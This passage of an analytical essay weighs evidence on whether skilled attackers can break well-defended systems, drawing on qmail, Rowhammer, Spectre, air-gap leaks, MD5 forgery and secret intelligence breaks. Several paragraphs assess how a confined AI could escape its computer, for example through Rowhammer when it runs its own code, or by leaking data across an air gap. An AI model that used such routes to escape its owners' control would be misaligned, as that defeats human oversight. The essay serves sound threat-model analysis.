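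AES's unbroken record also covers only the mathematical function, while attackers usually face a program that runs it on a computer. In 2005 Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered the AES key of an encrypted disk without breaking the cipher, by measuring the processor's cache for 65 milliseconds. They needed a program running on the same machine. Chip makers have since built AES into their processors as special instructions that don't leak in this way.

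### How qmail's record ended

Bernstein, who counted the broken designs in NIST's contest, also wrote qmail, a program that handles email for a server. The leading mail program of the 1990s had repeated security holes. Bernstein divided qmail into small programs, none of which relied on the others being secure, and in 1997 offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. Ten years later nobody had collected the money, though qmail was running on perhaps a million servers.

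Anyone with a working exploit for so many mail servers could have sold it for far more than the $500 prize, so the unclaimed prize is weak evidence that nobody had secretly found one. It is better evidence that no researcher who wanted the credit had succeeded.

In 2005 Georgi Guninski reported that qmail could miscalculate the size of a very large piece of data and write past the end of the memory set aside for it. This could happen only on a 64-bit computer that let a qmail program use several gigabytes of memory. Bernstein rejected the claim and did not pay him a reward, saying that nobody gave the program that received mail so much memory. Most people went on treating qmail's record as clean.

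Qualys re-examined Guninski's flaw in 2020. Its researchers found that the usual memory limit applied to the program that received messages but not to another that delivered them. They could run commands on a server with Debian's standard installation of qmail by sending it an enormous message. (Debian is a widely used version of Linux.) Because Bernstein had divided qmail into parts, the attackers still could not gain administrator access.

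Qmail was therefore strong for its time, and it later kept its reputation because people neglected a known flaw. The code had not changed, but computers had gained far more memory than Bernstein had allowed for. The flaw had been public for fifteen years before anyone showed how to use it, partly because an expert had explained why it didn't matter.

### Are the unbroken systems a selected sample too?

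Believers in superhuman hackers can reply that selection also distorts the sceptics' evidence. A system drops off any list of unbroken systems once someone breaks it, so the list contains only survivors. In early 2026 a sceptic might have included Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection against memory corruption that Apple spent five years building into its chips. *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature* (Witts, 2026) reports that in May a small team got past it on a Mac in under a week with an AI model's help. A sceptic making the list today will leave it out. Similarly, hardly anyone now mentions that Oracle advertised its database as "unbreakable" in 2001 and that researchers published a series of holes in the company's products within months.

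The objection is correct about lists made in hindsight, because luck alone leaves some survivors. It has much less force when somebody named the systems before the results came in, as NIST named the five AES finalists in 1999. If each had run a 10 per cent risk every year, independently of the others, the chance that all five would last twenty years, as they did, is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000. The five designs were not fully independent, since the same cryptographers attacked them with the same methods, but luck is still a poor explanation. OpenBSD comes somewhere in between. Its developers made their boast in advance and raised the count twice when they had to, which a list of survivors never does. But they also decide what counts, and the boast is famous partly because it has held up better than Oracle's.

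Most of the survivors are also small or expose little to attack, which the objection doesn't explain. AES fits into a few hundred lines of code, and seL4 into fewer than ten thousand. A fresh OpenBSD machine offers the network very little to attack, and qmail was small and divided into parts. The argument about superhuman attackers concerns complex systems, so someone who believes it can accept all of these records without changing their view. The helicopter is a harder case for the believer, because it was a complex machine and the camera's software ran on ordinary Linux. Boeing's engineers arranged the computer so that the flight would be safe even after an attacker had taken over that software, rather than trying to make the software unbreakable. They then let DARPA's team start with control of it.

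## Which kinds of attack stayed in the laboratory, and why?

Rowhammer and Spectre work in demonstrations, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that criminals or spies have used either against a real victim. The same seems true of the air-gap methods that Guri and other researchers have published. A sceptic can argue that an attack that goes unused for a decade doesn't matter much. Whether that is right depends on how many working attacks go unused in general, and on why these ones did.

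### How many vulnerabilities attackers use

As far as anyone can tell, attackers don't use most published vulnerabilities. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) compared the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, with records of attacks from July 2016 to the end of 2022. They found attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 vulnerabilities, or 6.4 per cent. They did this to improve the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability in the next 30 days.

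The share has hardly changed since. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts it at about 6 per cent of 237,687 vulnerabilities, and reports that half of the exploited ones never reached more than one organisation in 5,000. The newest figures come from Empirical Security, which maintains EPSS. Its *Empirical Foundation* reports that the company's sensors have detected attacks on more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, and its *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives the number published by June 2026 as just over 318,000. Together, these figures imply a share of a little under 6 per cent.

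A press release from Empirical Security (2026) contradicts this, stating that only 1 in 40 vulnerabilities is ever exploited. The release also gives 0.025 (1 in 40) as the score of a random guess in the company's test of EPSS. In tests of this type, that score usually equals the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited during the test period. So 1 in 40 is probably the share exploited in a short period, and 6 per cent is probably the better figure for the share ever exploited.

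The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. It includes a vulnerability only if there is clear evidence of real attacks and a known remedy. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that the catalogue may miss targeted attacks because it covers only publicly confirmed ones. The catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), and 1,766 by November 2026, according to Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026). The later figure is about half of one per cent of all published vulnerabilities.

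The sharp rise in the number of flaws found in 2026 has lowered the proportion further. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that the half-yearly ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in early 2026. Attackers exploited 10 per cent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but the number published rose by 45 per cent. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent. That share will probably rise, since half of all exploited vulnerabilities are first attacked more than four months after publication.

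The EPSS data come from intrusion detectors and decoy machines, which mostly compare traffic with the known signatures of particular attacks. They record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and can't distinguish a criminal from a researcher scanning the internet, which inflates the 6 per cent. But a detector misses any attack whose signature it lacks, and different detectors pick up different attacks. Garrity's company ran vulnerable decoys that caught attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities newly exploited in early 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

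The records are almost useless for judging whether the three famous examples have been used in real attacks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors favour attacks that arrive over a network and are poor at detecting attacks from inside a machine or from someone near it. Rowhammer and Spectre attacks normally run inside the machine, and air-gap leaks need a receiver nearby, so the EPSS data would probably look the same even if spies had used all three last year.

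The data show that working attacks often go unused. Jacobs and colleagues found published exploit code for 24,133 vulnerabilities, nearly twice as many as anyone saw under attack, so at least 49 per cent of those with public code were never seen in use. Some of the code is older than the sensors, and some may not work well. Still, attackers could download thousands of these exploits for free and apparently never used them. The disuse of Rowhammer is therefore weak evidence that there is something wrong with it.

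### Rowhammer's record since 2014

Manufacturers responded to the first Rowhammer papers with a defence called Target Row Refresh. The memory chip detects rows that a program switches on unusually often and rewrites their neighbours before any bits flip. But the chip can track only a few rows, so researchers learned to get past the defence by switching on decoy rows as well. An attack called Blacksmith, which hammered the rows meant to cause flips harder than the decoys, produced up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte in DDR4, the generation of memory that came into use around 2014.

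The next generation, DDR5, seemed much more resistant at first. *TFL* (2026) recounts that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on it, flipped bits in only one of ten modules. Later work traced the difficulty to extra defences and to the way processors schedule memory accesses; the memory cells were no sturdier. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google then worked out how the new defence was timed. An attack had to stay synchronised with thousands of refresh operations, which existing methods failed to do. *Phoenix* describes an attack that detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 devices the team tested, and took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. All the memory came from SK Hynix, so this doesn't prove that all DDR5 is vulnerable. But ZenHammer's nine failures were weak evidence that DDR5 was mostly safe,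 because they reflected the limits of the attack more than the strength of the memory.

Attacks on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, developed the same way in little more than a year. In July 2025, *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight flipped bits on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card, and none on the two other models tested. *GPUBreach* (2026) used such flips to let an ordinary program with GPU access take over the whole computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then raised the number of flips on the A6000 from the original 16 per gigabyte to 114,488.

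Lin and colleagues did it by studying how the GPU handles memory. To save time, the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row when they come from the same group of threads, so earlier attackers who tried to hit a row harder wasted most of their requests. Lin and colleagues spread the requests over different groups. They also found that the memory's defence acted only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which left long stretches for undisturbed hammering. All four of their cards were workstation models. The cards on which *GPUHammer* found nothing included the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory, and *GPUThor* did not test that type.

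Researchers choose the machines they test, so a fairer test would use whatever machines people own. FlippyR.AM, a project presented at the CCC congress, an annual meeting of hackers in Germany, came close to this. Its organisers gave volunteers a program that identified a computer's memory and automatically tried seven Rowhammer tools on it. The volunteers returned 1,006 sets of results from 822 systems. Bits flipped in 126 of the sets, or 12.5 per cent, compared with 85 per cent of the modules in Kim's original laboratory test. In half of the unsuccessful sets, the program had already failed to work out how the computer arranges its memory. Volunteers aren't a random sample either, and a flipped bit is only the first step towards taking over a machine. But an attack that gets started on one computer in eight would be good enough for a criminal who could try it on a million.

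### Eight conditions for a Rowhammer attack

A LessWrong commenter who writes as anonymousaisafety, and who described a career spent on hardware and software systems, argued in 2022 that Rowhammer's absence from the wild was no accident. The attack works, according to the commenter, only under these conditions:

1. The attacker knows exactly what hardware the target has.
2. The attacker also knows its operating system and other software.
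3. The attacker knows which bits are worth flipping and where they are.
4. The target runs the attacker's code.
5. The code can run undisturbed for minutes or even days.
6. The target does not scan its memory and repair errors faster than the attacker makes them. If it uses error correction, the attacker knows the method.
7. The target is not a set of separate computers that vote on each result.
8. The target does not crash first.

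The commenter concluded that dozens of hardware vulnerabilities exist mainly to lengthen researchers' publication lists. In the commenter's view, most new papers repeat an old attack on hardware that has newer defences, while real attackers still leave infected USB drives for people to find.

People who build defences agree about the first condition. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* acknowledges that an attacker needs an in-depth understanding of the particular memory system. But the attacker doesn't always need it in advance. The FlippyR.AM program started with no information about each computer and collected enough to flip bits one time in eight. Lin and colleagues also assume that the attacker maps the GPU's memory after gaining access, by timing its responses.

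Knowing the software is easy when millions of machines run the same version. Finding the right bits is harder, but researchers have had ways to do it since Seaborn and Dullien filled a machine's memory with page tables in 2015. *GPUBreach* targets page tables more precisely by working out when and where the GPU's software will put a new one.

The condition that the target must run the attacker's code has held up best. *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) lists attacks from one virtual machine on another, from malicious websites and over a network, but the first two require the target to run the attacker's code, as the commenter had pointed out. Attacks over a network are a partial exception. In 2018 Andrei Tatar and colleagues took over a server program with network traffic alone, but only because the server's network card let other machines read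 and write the server's memory directly. Nethammer, another method in the commenter's discussion, doesn't need such a card but can't control which bits flip. *Thunderhammer* (2025) describes flipping bits with a device plugged into an expansion slot or a Thunderbolt port, which requires physical access.

Whether a confined AI meets this condition depends on what its owners let it do. An AI that only returns text can't control the order in which the chip reads its memory, but one that writes and runs its own programs on the machine can partly control it.

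Later attacks have weakened the conditions about time and error correction. An attack that takes 109 seconds does not need to go undisturbed for long. Error correction is the main protection NVIDIA recommends against Rowhammer on its GPUs. The A6000 stores extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three flip, it may change the wrong bit and continue with bad data. With the protection switched off, Lin and colleagues found two such triple flips and 387 double flips across their four cards. They then switched it on for the A6000 and still took over the machine. Even a detected double flip was useful to them, because the GPU took about ten milliseconds to stop the running programs, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted data in the meantime.

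The same experiments support what the commenter wrote about crashes. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it, which can take 20 minutes on a cloud service. After nine such errors in one bank of memory, the card reports itself as defective. An attacker who needs many attempts will therefore cause repeated breakdowns, which a watchful owner would almost certainly notice.

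None of these papers tested a set of computers that vote on each result, or a tiny processor that scans its whole memory many times a second. As far as anyone has shown, such systems, which engineers build for satellites and aircraft, remain safe from Rowhammer. The commenter's list is a good guide to designing a machine that resists the attack. It is a weaker argument that the attack is unimportant, because cloud providers rent out general-purpose machines to run strangers' code, and nearly all of the conditions can be met there.

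Despite the complaint about repetition, repeating an old attack on hardware with a new defence can show that the defence failed. *ρHammer* (2025) did this for recent Intel processors on which earlier methods no longer worked. *Rowhammer* (Cojocar and Leong, 2026), written for Intel, lists bypassed defences and changes in the resources attackers need among the lessons of the past decade. Google helped design the industry's planned defence, in which memory counts every activation of every row instead of sampling a few.

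### Spectre and the air gap

A Spectre attacker usually has to run code on the same processor as the victim. The attacker also needs a suitable sequence of instructions in the victim's program, a precise way to measure time, and some idea of where the secret is. Without code on the machine, the attack is very slow. In 2018 Michael Schwarz and colleagues read a computer's memory over a network, using only the timing of its replies, at 15 bits an hour. At that rate, a 256-bit key would take 17 hours to read if the attacker already knew where to look.

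The attack can be fast enough when the attacker can run code on the machine. In September 2025 a group at ETH Zurich published VMScape, in which a customer's virtual machine reads memory from the software that hosts it, by a route that seven years of repairs had left open. It worked on AMD processors with default settings. On one recent model it read about 32 bytes a second, so an attacker who had found the same 256-bit key could read it in about one second.

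The nearest thing to a real-world Spectre attack came in 2021, when the security researcher Julien Voisin found working exploits for Linux and Windows on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files. They seemed to come from a commercial kit for testing security, and nobody linked them to a victim. A victim might not have noticed, because reading memory in this way leaves no trace in ordinary logs. The LessWrong post that called Spectre very minor was right about the visible damage, but the damage was small partly because makers of processors, browsers and operating systems put considerable effort into changing their products as soon as they learned of the flaw.

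Air-gap leaks have the most restrictive conditions. The attacker needs a program on the isolated machine, a receiver nearby, and a secret small enough to send slowly. Guri is still publishing new versions, including one from 2025 in which a smartwatch picks up ultrasound from a computer's speaker. One of the faster methods, RAMBO, sends 1,000 bits a second using radio signals from the computer's memory, which is enough to send a long encryption key in a few seconds. A terabyte, roughly the size of a large AI model, would take about 250 years, so an AI could not copy itself out this way.

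Real attackers cross air gaps with USB drives. In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software built for isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data in or out, and ESET found no confirmed or suspected use of the acoustic or electromagnetic methods in the research papers.

Older espionage cases look different. In 1984 American investigators discovered that Soviet agents had hidden devices in 16 electric typewriters used by US diplomats in the Soviet Union. The devices detected each keystroke and radioed it to a listening post. A typewriter has no USB port or network connection, so the agents had to use a harder method.

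### Why attackers leave working attacks unused

An attack can stay in the laboratory because it doesn't work elsewhere, or because attackers have something easier. The FlippyR.AM results suggest the first explanation, since the automatic attack failed on seven in eight computers. The USB drives in ESET's report suggest the second. Both explanations can apply to the same attack, but they lead to different forecasts. An attack that doesn't work outside the laboratory will fail even for a determined attacker until somebody improves it, while one that is merely unnecessary will appear once the easier methods stop working.

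Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley set out the second explanation in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most internet users leave many routes open to attack and come to no harm in a given year, even though security experts like to say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because a criminal who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts they would open are worth.

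Let c be the cost of trying an attack on one person, s the share of attempts that succeed and g the gain from a success. The attack pays only if

sg > c.

Suppose it costs $2 to find out the name of a person's dog, one name in a thousand opens an account, and an open account is worth $500. For each person targeted, the criminal spends $2 and earns 50 cents on average, a loss of $1.50. The attack would work on a thousand people in a million, but nobody will carry it out because it loses money.

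*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* draws a related distinction between attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims and attacks that need fresh effort for each victim. An attacker who makes that effort has to find and recognise people who are much more valuable than average. Rowhammer needs this kind of effort, at least for now, because so much depends on the particular machine.

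This explains ordinary crime convincingly, but it gives little reassurance about a capable AI, because the conclusion depends on c. If software can find a dog's name for one cent, the same attack earns 49 cents a person, and the million people who were safe yesterday become worth attacking even though their defences haven't changed. If an AI system can study a memory chip for a few dollars, the labour Rowhammer requires will no longer keep criminals from using it. Not every cost would fall that far, since Google's partners needed specially built circuit boards to learn how DDR5's defences work.

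The profit rule also depends on the attacker having many possible victims. A criminal who finds one bank customer too difficult moves on to the next, but a spy who wants one ministry's files can't take another's instead. An AI trying to get out of one guarded computer is in the same position as the spy. If its owners have closed the easy routes, it has no easier attack to choose, and all that matters is whether the difficult one works.

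An attack that relies on precisely timed electrical faults can leave the laboratory when a target is well defended and people badly want to open it, as happened with Microsoft's Xbox 360 games console. The console would run only software that Microsoft had approved, and by 2011 the company had closed the known software routes into its newer versions. Hobbyists then found that they could slow the processor down and send it a very short reset pulse at the moment it compared two numbers to check the software. The pulse was too short to restart the processor but often made the comparison come out wrong. Most attempts failed, so they built a cheap chip that kept trying until one worked, and many owners had the chip installed. If the console had been easier to break into, this attack would have stayed in the laboratory.

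### From theory to spyware

The collision attack on MD5 is the clearest case of an attack that spent years in research papers before spies used it. MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, is a hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of 128 bits. A collision is a pair of files with the same fingerprint. When a company signs a file digitally, it signs the fingerprint, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful one that collide, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

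In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found collisions in the central component of MD5 and advised people to stop relying on MD5, though nobody could yet produce a collision in the complete function. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced one in August 2004, but their two files were nearly identical and meaningless, so sceptics could reasonably doubt that anyone would be harmed. By 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger had a method that started with two different texts chosen by the attacker and added data to each until their MD5 hashes matched.

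In December 2008 Stevens and six colleagues used this to forge a certificate that every major browser would trust. They could have used it to impersonate any secure website. The calculation ran on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. They gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it. Companies that issued certificates hurried to abandon MD5.

In May 2012 security companies announced the discovery of Flame, a large piece of spyware on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It could spread through a local network by posing as an update signed by Microsoft. Stevens examined the signing certificate that June and concluded that Flame's makers had used an MD5 collision, found with an unpublished variant of the method. The certificate dated from February 2010, fourteen years after Dobbertin's warning and fourteen months after the PlayStation demonstration.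 For more than two years, anyone listing attacks that had never left the laboratory would have wrongly included forged MD5 certificates.

Flame is one case, chosen because its attack left the laboratory, so it doesn't show what proportion of laboratory attacks will do the same. It does support the idea that attackers turn to a harder method when an easier one stops working. Flame's makers started from a Microsoft service that issued certificates for software licensing and still used MD5. On Windows XP and earlier, an ordinary certificate from that service was enough to sign a false update. Windows Vista and later versions rejected updates signed with those certificates, so the spies needed the MD5 collision.

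## How many successful attacks are missing from the public record?

Flame's makers had good reason to hide their forged certificate, because a victim who learns of an attack can change the system and shut the spy out. A secret break is a successful attack, or knowledge of one, that somebody kept from the public. Intelligence agencies have the most money and the strongest motive to keep their breaks secret, while a criminal who wants a ransom has to announce the attack. Public reports may therefore leave out many of the most skilful attacks and make the best attackers look weaker than they are.

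### Enigma

In the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted their radio messages with Enigma, a machine that used rotating wheels to replace each letter with another. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the military version in December 1932. Poland shared its methods with Britain and France in 1939, and by early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

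Most of the world learned of the Enigma codebreaking in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer who had helped distribute the decrypted messages, published *The Ultra Secret*. That was 42 years after Rejewski's success and 29 years after the end of the war, though books in Polish and French had told parts of the story a few years earlier. Thousands of people kept quiet about Enigma for decades, which is a counterexample to the common argument that a large secret can't exist because somebody would have talked.

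The German navy suspected several times that Enigma had been broken, usually after losing ships or submarines in odd circumstances. Each time its investigators decided that Enigma was safe and blamed something else, such as spies or radar. The British encouraged such mistakes. When they had located a convoy from a decrypted message, they often sent a reconnaissance plane for its crews to see before attacking. The navy would have had no proof of a break whether or not Enigma was secure, so by Bayes' rule the lack of proof should hardly have reassured it.

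### The attack that IBM kept quiet about

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the US government's cipher for unclassified data from 1977. IBM designed it with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and refused to explain how it had chosen the S-boxes, eight small tables that scramble the data. Critics suspected that the tables hid a weakness only the agency could use.

In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack class, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, where the two messages in each pair differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which flips a bit of the data wherever the key has a one. If messages x and y both meet the same key k, the difference between them doesn't change:

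(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y.

The attacker can track the difference past the key without knowing the key. Only the tables make the difference hard to predict. If the tables are badly chosen, some differences turn into others so often that the attacker can predict the result many rounds later, and the pairs that match the prediction reveal bits of the key.

DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Biham and Shamir's best pattern survived two rounds about once in 234 tries, and it had to do so six times in a row. That happens about once in

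234⁶ ≈ 2⁴⁷

tries, so an attacker would need to have roughly 140 trillion chosen messages encrypted with the same key. Randomly chosen tables would have made the cipher much weaker.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained in 1994 that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. The NSA knew about the attack too. After discussions with the agency, IBM kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The technique later easily broke FEAL, a cipher that Japanese designers published in 1987.

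The critics were right that the DES tables had a secret purpose, which was to defend the cipher against attack. Their complaint about the key length was better founded. The NSA had persuaded IBM that 56 bits were enough, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another.

### A leaked exploit

EternalBlue was a secret exploit that let an attacker take over a Windows computer without a password, through a flaw in the system's file-sharing service. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a month later an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit with other NSA tools.

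On 12 May 2017 criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. Before the leak, no public list of attacks could have included EternalBlue. The security company Symantec later reported that a second espionage group, widely thought to be Chinese, had been using a version of another of the leaked tools since March 2016. At least two groups therefore knew about that tool before the public did.

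### Inside a private stockpile

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), written for the research institute RAND, measured how long zero-day exploits stay secret. It analysed more than 200 of them, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY. More than half of the exploits used vulnerabilities that were still publicly unknown in March 2016.

An exploit's life began when one of the group's researchers found the vulnerability and ended when the vulnerability became public. Ablon and Bogart estimated the average life at 6.9 years, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a vulnerability that reliably predicted how long it would last. Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit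 took a median of 22 days.

These figures give a rough size for one group's hidden stock. Two hundred exploits in 14 years is about 14 a year, and with an average life of 6.9 years, a group working at that pace would eventually hold

14 × 6.9 ≈ 97

secret exploits at any one time. That is close to the number that BUSBY actually had left. Nobody outside the business knows how many such groups there are, or how much their stocks overlap, so multiplying this by a number of groups would be guesswork.

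Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often outsiders found the same flaws. Other people discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile in a typical year, under 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. The yearly figure seems low given that the exploits had an average life of 6.9 years. If the risk of exposure were constant, that average would mean that about 13 per cent became public each year. But 5.7 per cent is the median of yearly results that varied widely, and the pace of discovery rose after 2008, so a range is safer than either number.

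The overlap can also give a rough idea of how many flaws exist. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of the next catch has marks. BUSBY's stockpile is like the marked fish, and a year of public disclosures is like the next catch, but here we know what share of the marked fish were caught rather than what share of the catch was marked. If public researchers find about 6 per cent of the stockpile in a year, and those flaws are as easy to find as others of the same kind, then they find only about one in 17 of all such flaws each year.

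That second condition is doubtful. Ablon and Bogart think private and public researchers may look for different flaws with different methods, in which case they would rarely find the same ones even if there were few flaws. But if some flaws are easy for everybody to find, the overlap is larger than it would otherwise be and the true total is higher than the estimate. A low overlap can mean that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find, and the study doesn't show which.

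The sample has other limits. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, objecting that exploits in Brown's experience last closer to one year, and three at most. The difference may depend partly on who found the exploits, since those that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, close to Brown's figure.

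Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on how the US government should decide which flaws to disclose, calls RAND's sample small and potentially idiosyncratic. It adds that critics of keeping flaws secret worry most about how often an adversary working in secret finds the same flaw, while RAND counted only flaws that became public. If two spy agencies find the same flaw and both keep quiet, RAND's method records no overlap. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, a conference talk on the study, Ablon agreed that comparing several private collections would be better, but the owners of those collections have an obvious reason to refuse.

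Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 publicly reported vulnerabilities and found that people independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. Public bug hunters probably search the same popular products in similar ways, so their finds should overlap more with each other than with a private stockpile. There seems to be no newer study of a private stockpile. Google's analysts publish a yearly count of zero-days that they know attackers used, which was 75 for 2024, but it leaves out every exploit that nobody caught.

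RAND's data also end before AI systems began searching for flaws on a large scale. Those searches have probably shortened the life of a typical secret exploit, since they find old flaws that a private group may have been holding. They also help private groups find replacements.

### The announcement of 2 December 2026

In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. They assessed that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Strictly, that rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so a few targets could be in danger now, or many later.

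In a separate release the same day, the NSA called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a significant threat. It advised owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and also urged a faster transition.

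Three days after the agencies' statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI added that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results Anthropic published in November. The companies restricted access to the findings and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

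As of early December, the public did not know which algorithms were affected, what an attack would cost, or whether the two companies had found the same weaknesses. In its technical guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several encryption methods, but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the guidance does not identify any of them as broken or weakened. The public therefore cannot infer from the list what the companies found.

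Nobody has published a proof of concept either, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies and agencies say. Their statements are fairly good evidence, because officials in two countries agree that something was found, and both companies now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They would probably not take on that much work for a rumour. But their actions show only that they take the weaknesses seriously, which cryptographers can do long before anyone can use a weakness to read a message.

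If a weakness has always existed, someone may have found it earlier. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. According to Soghoian, the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, yet the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

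The details may come out fairly soon. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that researchers were giving the industry time to act before any techniques became public, which is normal practice for a serious flaw (TechSpot, *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries*). Later discoveries may stay hidden for longer. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the NSA might require researchers who do this work with AI to hold security clearances and show the agency their findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such work. The agency has disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). If requirements like these take effect, the public record of broken encryption will become less complete as AI systems get better at breaking it.

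### What leaks and old files can tell us

Every leak or declassified file raises the minimum number of secret breaks, but none sets a maximum, because agencies may have others that are still secret. These sources also give a misleading idea of how long secrets last, because they only cover secrets that have come out. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of print for 16 years after IBM found it, and EternalBlue stayed secret for at least five. A break from 1990 that comes out in 2040 would be missing from any average calculated today, so the true average is probably longer.

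Leaks can also reveal an agency's failures, which are evidence of the limits of its powers. In 2014 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published NSA documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. They described "major" problems in reading messages sent through Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, and files encrypted with a free program called TrueCrypt. Most of the documents dated from around 2012, so they show limits on what the agency could do then, as far as the people who wrote them knew.

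The design of DES gives a similar clue about an earlier period. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which needs fewer messages to break DES than Biham and Shamir's attack. The S-boxes have no special protection against it, so the NSA had probably not discovered it by 1974, though the agency may have known about it and chosen not to tell IBM.

An agency can also reveal its lead over public researchers by repairing a public standard. In 1995 the NSA added one small step to a hash function that the government had recently adopted, and said only that the change corrected a flaw. Two French cryptographers published an attack on the original version in 1998. The NSA was about three years ahead of public researchers, compared with at least 16 for DES. The gap may have narrowed as more academics took up cryptography. But the NSA had reason to repair these two standards because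 Americans relied on them. If it found a weakness in a cipher that only its targets used, it would have no reason to repair it, and outsiders would have no sign that it had found one.

### Can secret successes make up for forgotten failures?

Believers in superhuman hackers may hope that the secret successes cancel out the forgotten failures. For that, the secret successes would have to be very numerous. Suppose the public knows of 90 successful attacks and has forgotten 1,000 failures. The true success rate is then 90 out of 1,090, or about 8 per cent. If there were also 100 secret breaks, it would rise to

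190 / 1,190 ≈ 16%.

To bring it up to half, there would have to be 910 secret breaks, about ten for every public one.

Even the 16 per cent is too high, because it includes an agency's secret successes and ignores its secret failures. Bletchley Park could not read the messages of German submarines in the Atlantic for most of 1942, after the navy added a fourth wheel to their Enigmas, and the public heard nothing of that failure at the time either. If the agency in the example failed 400 times while succeeding 100 times, the overall rate is

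190 / 1,590 ≈ 12%.

Counting hidden attempts moves the overall success rate towards the rate among those attempts. The change can be large when the hidden attempts have a high success rate, as they did in the unpublished tests of American weapons that GAO reviewed. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how often their attempts succeed, and a leak of their best exploits doesn't reveal it.

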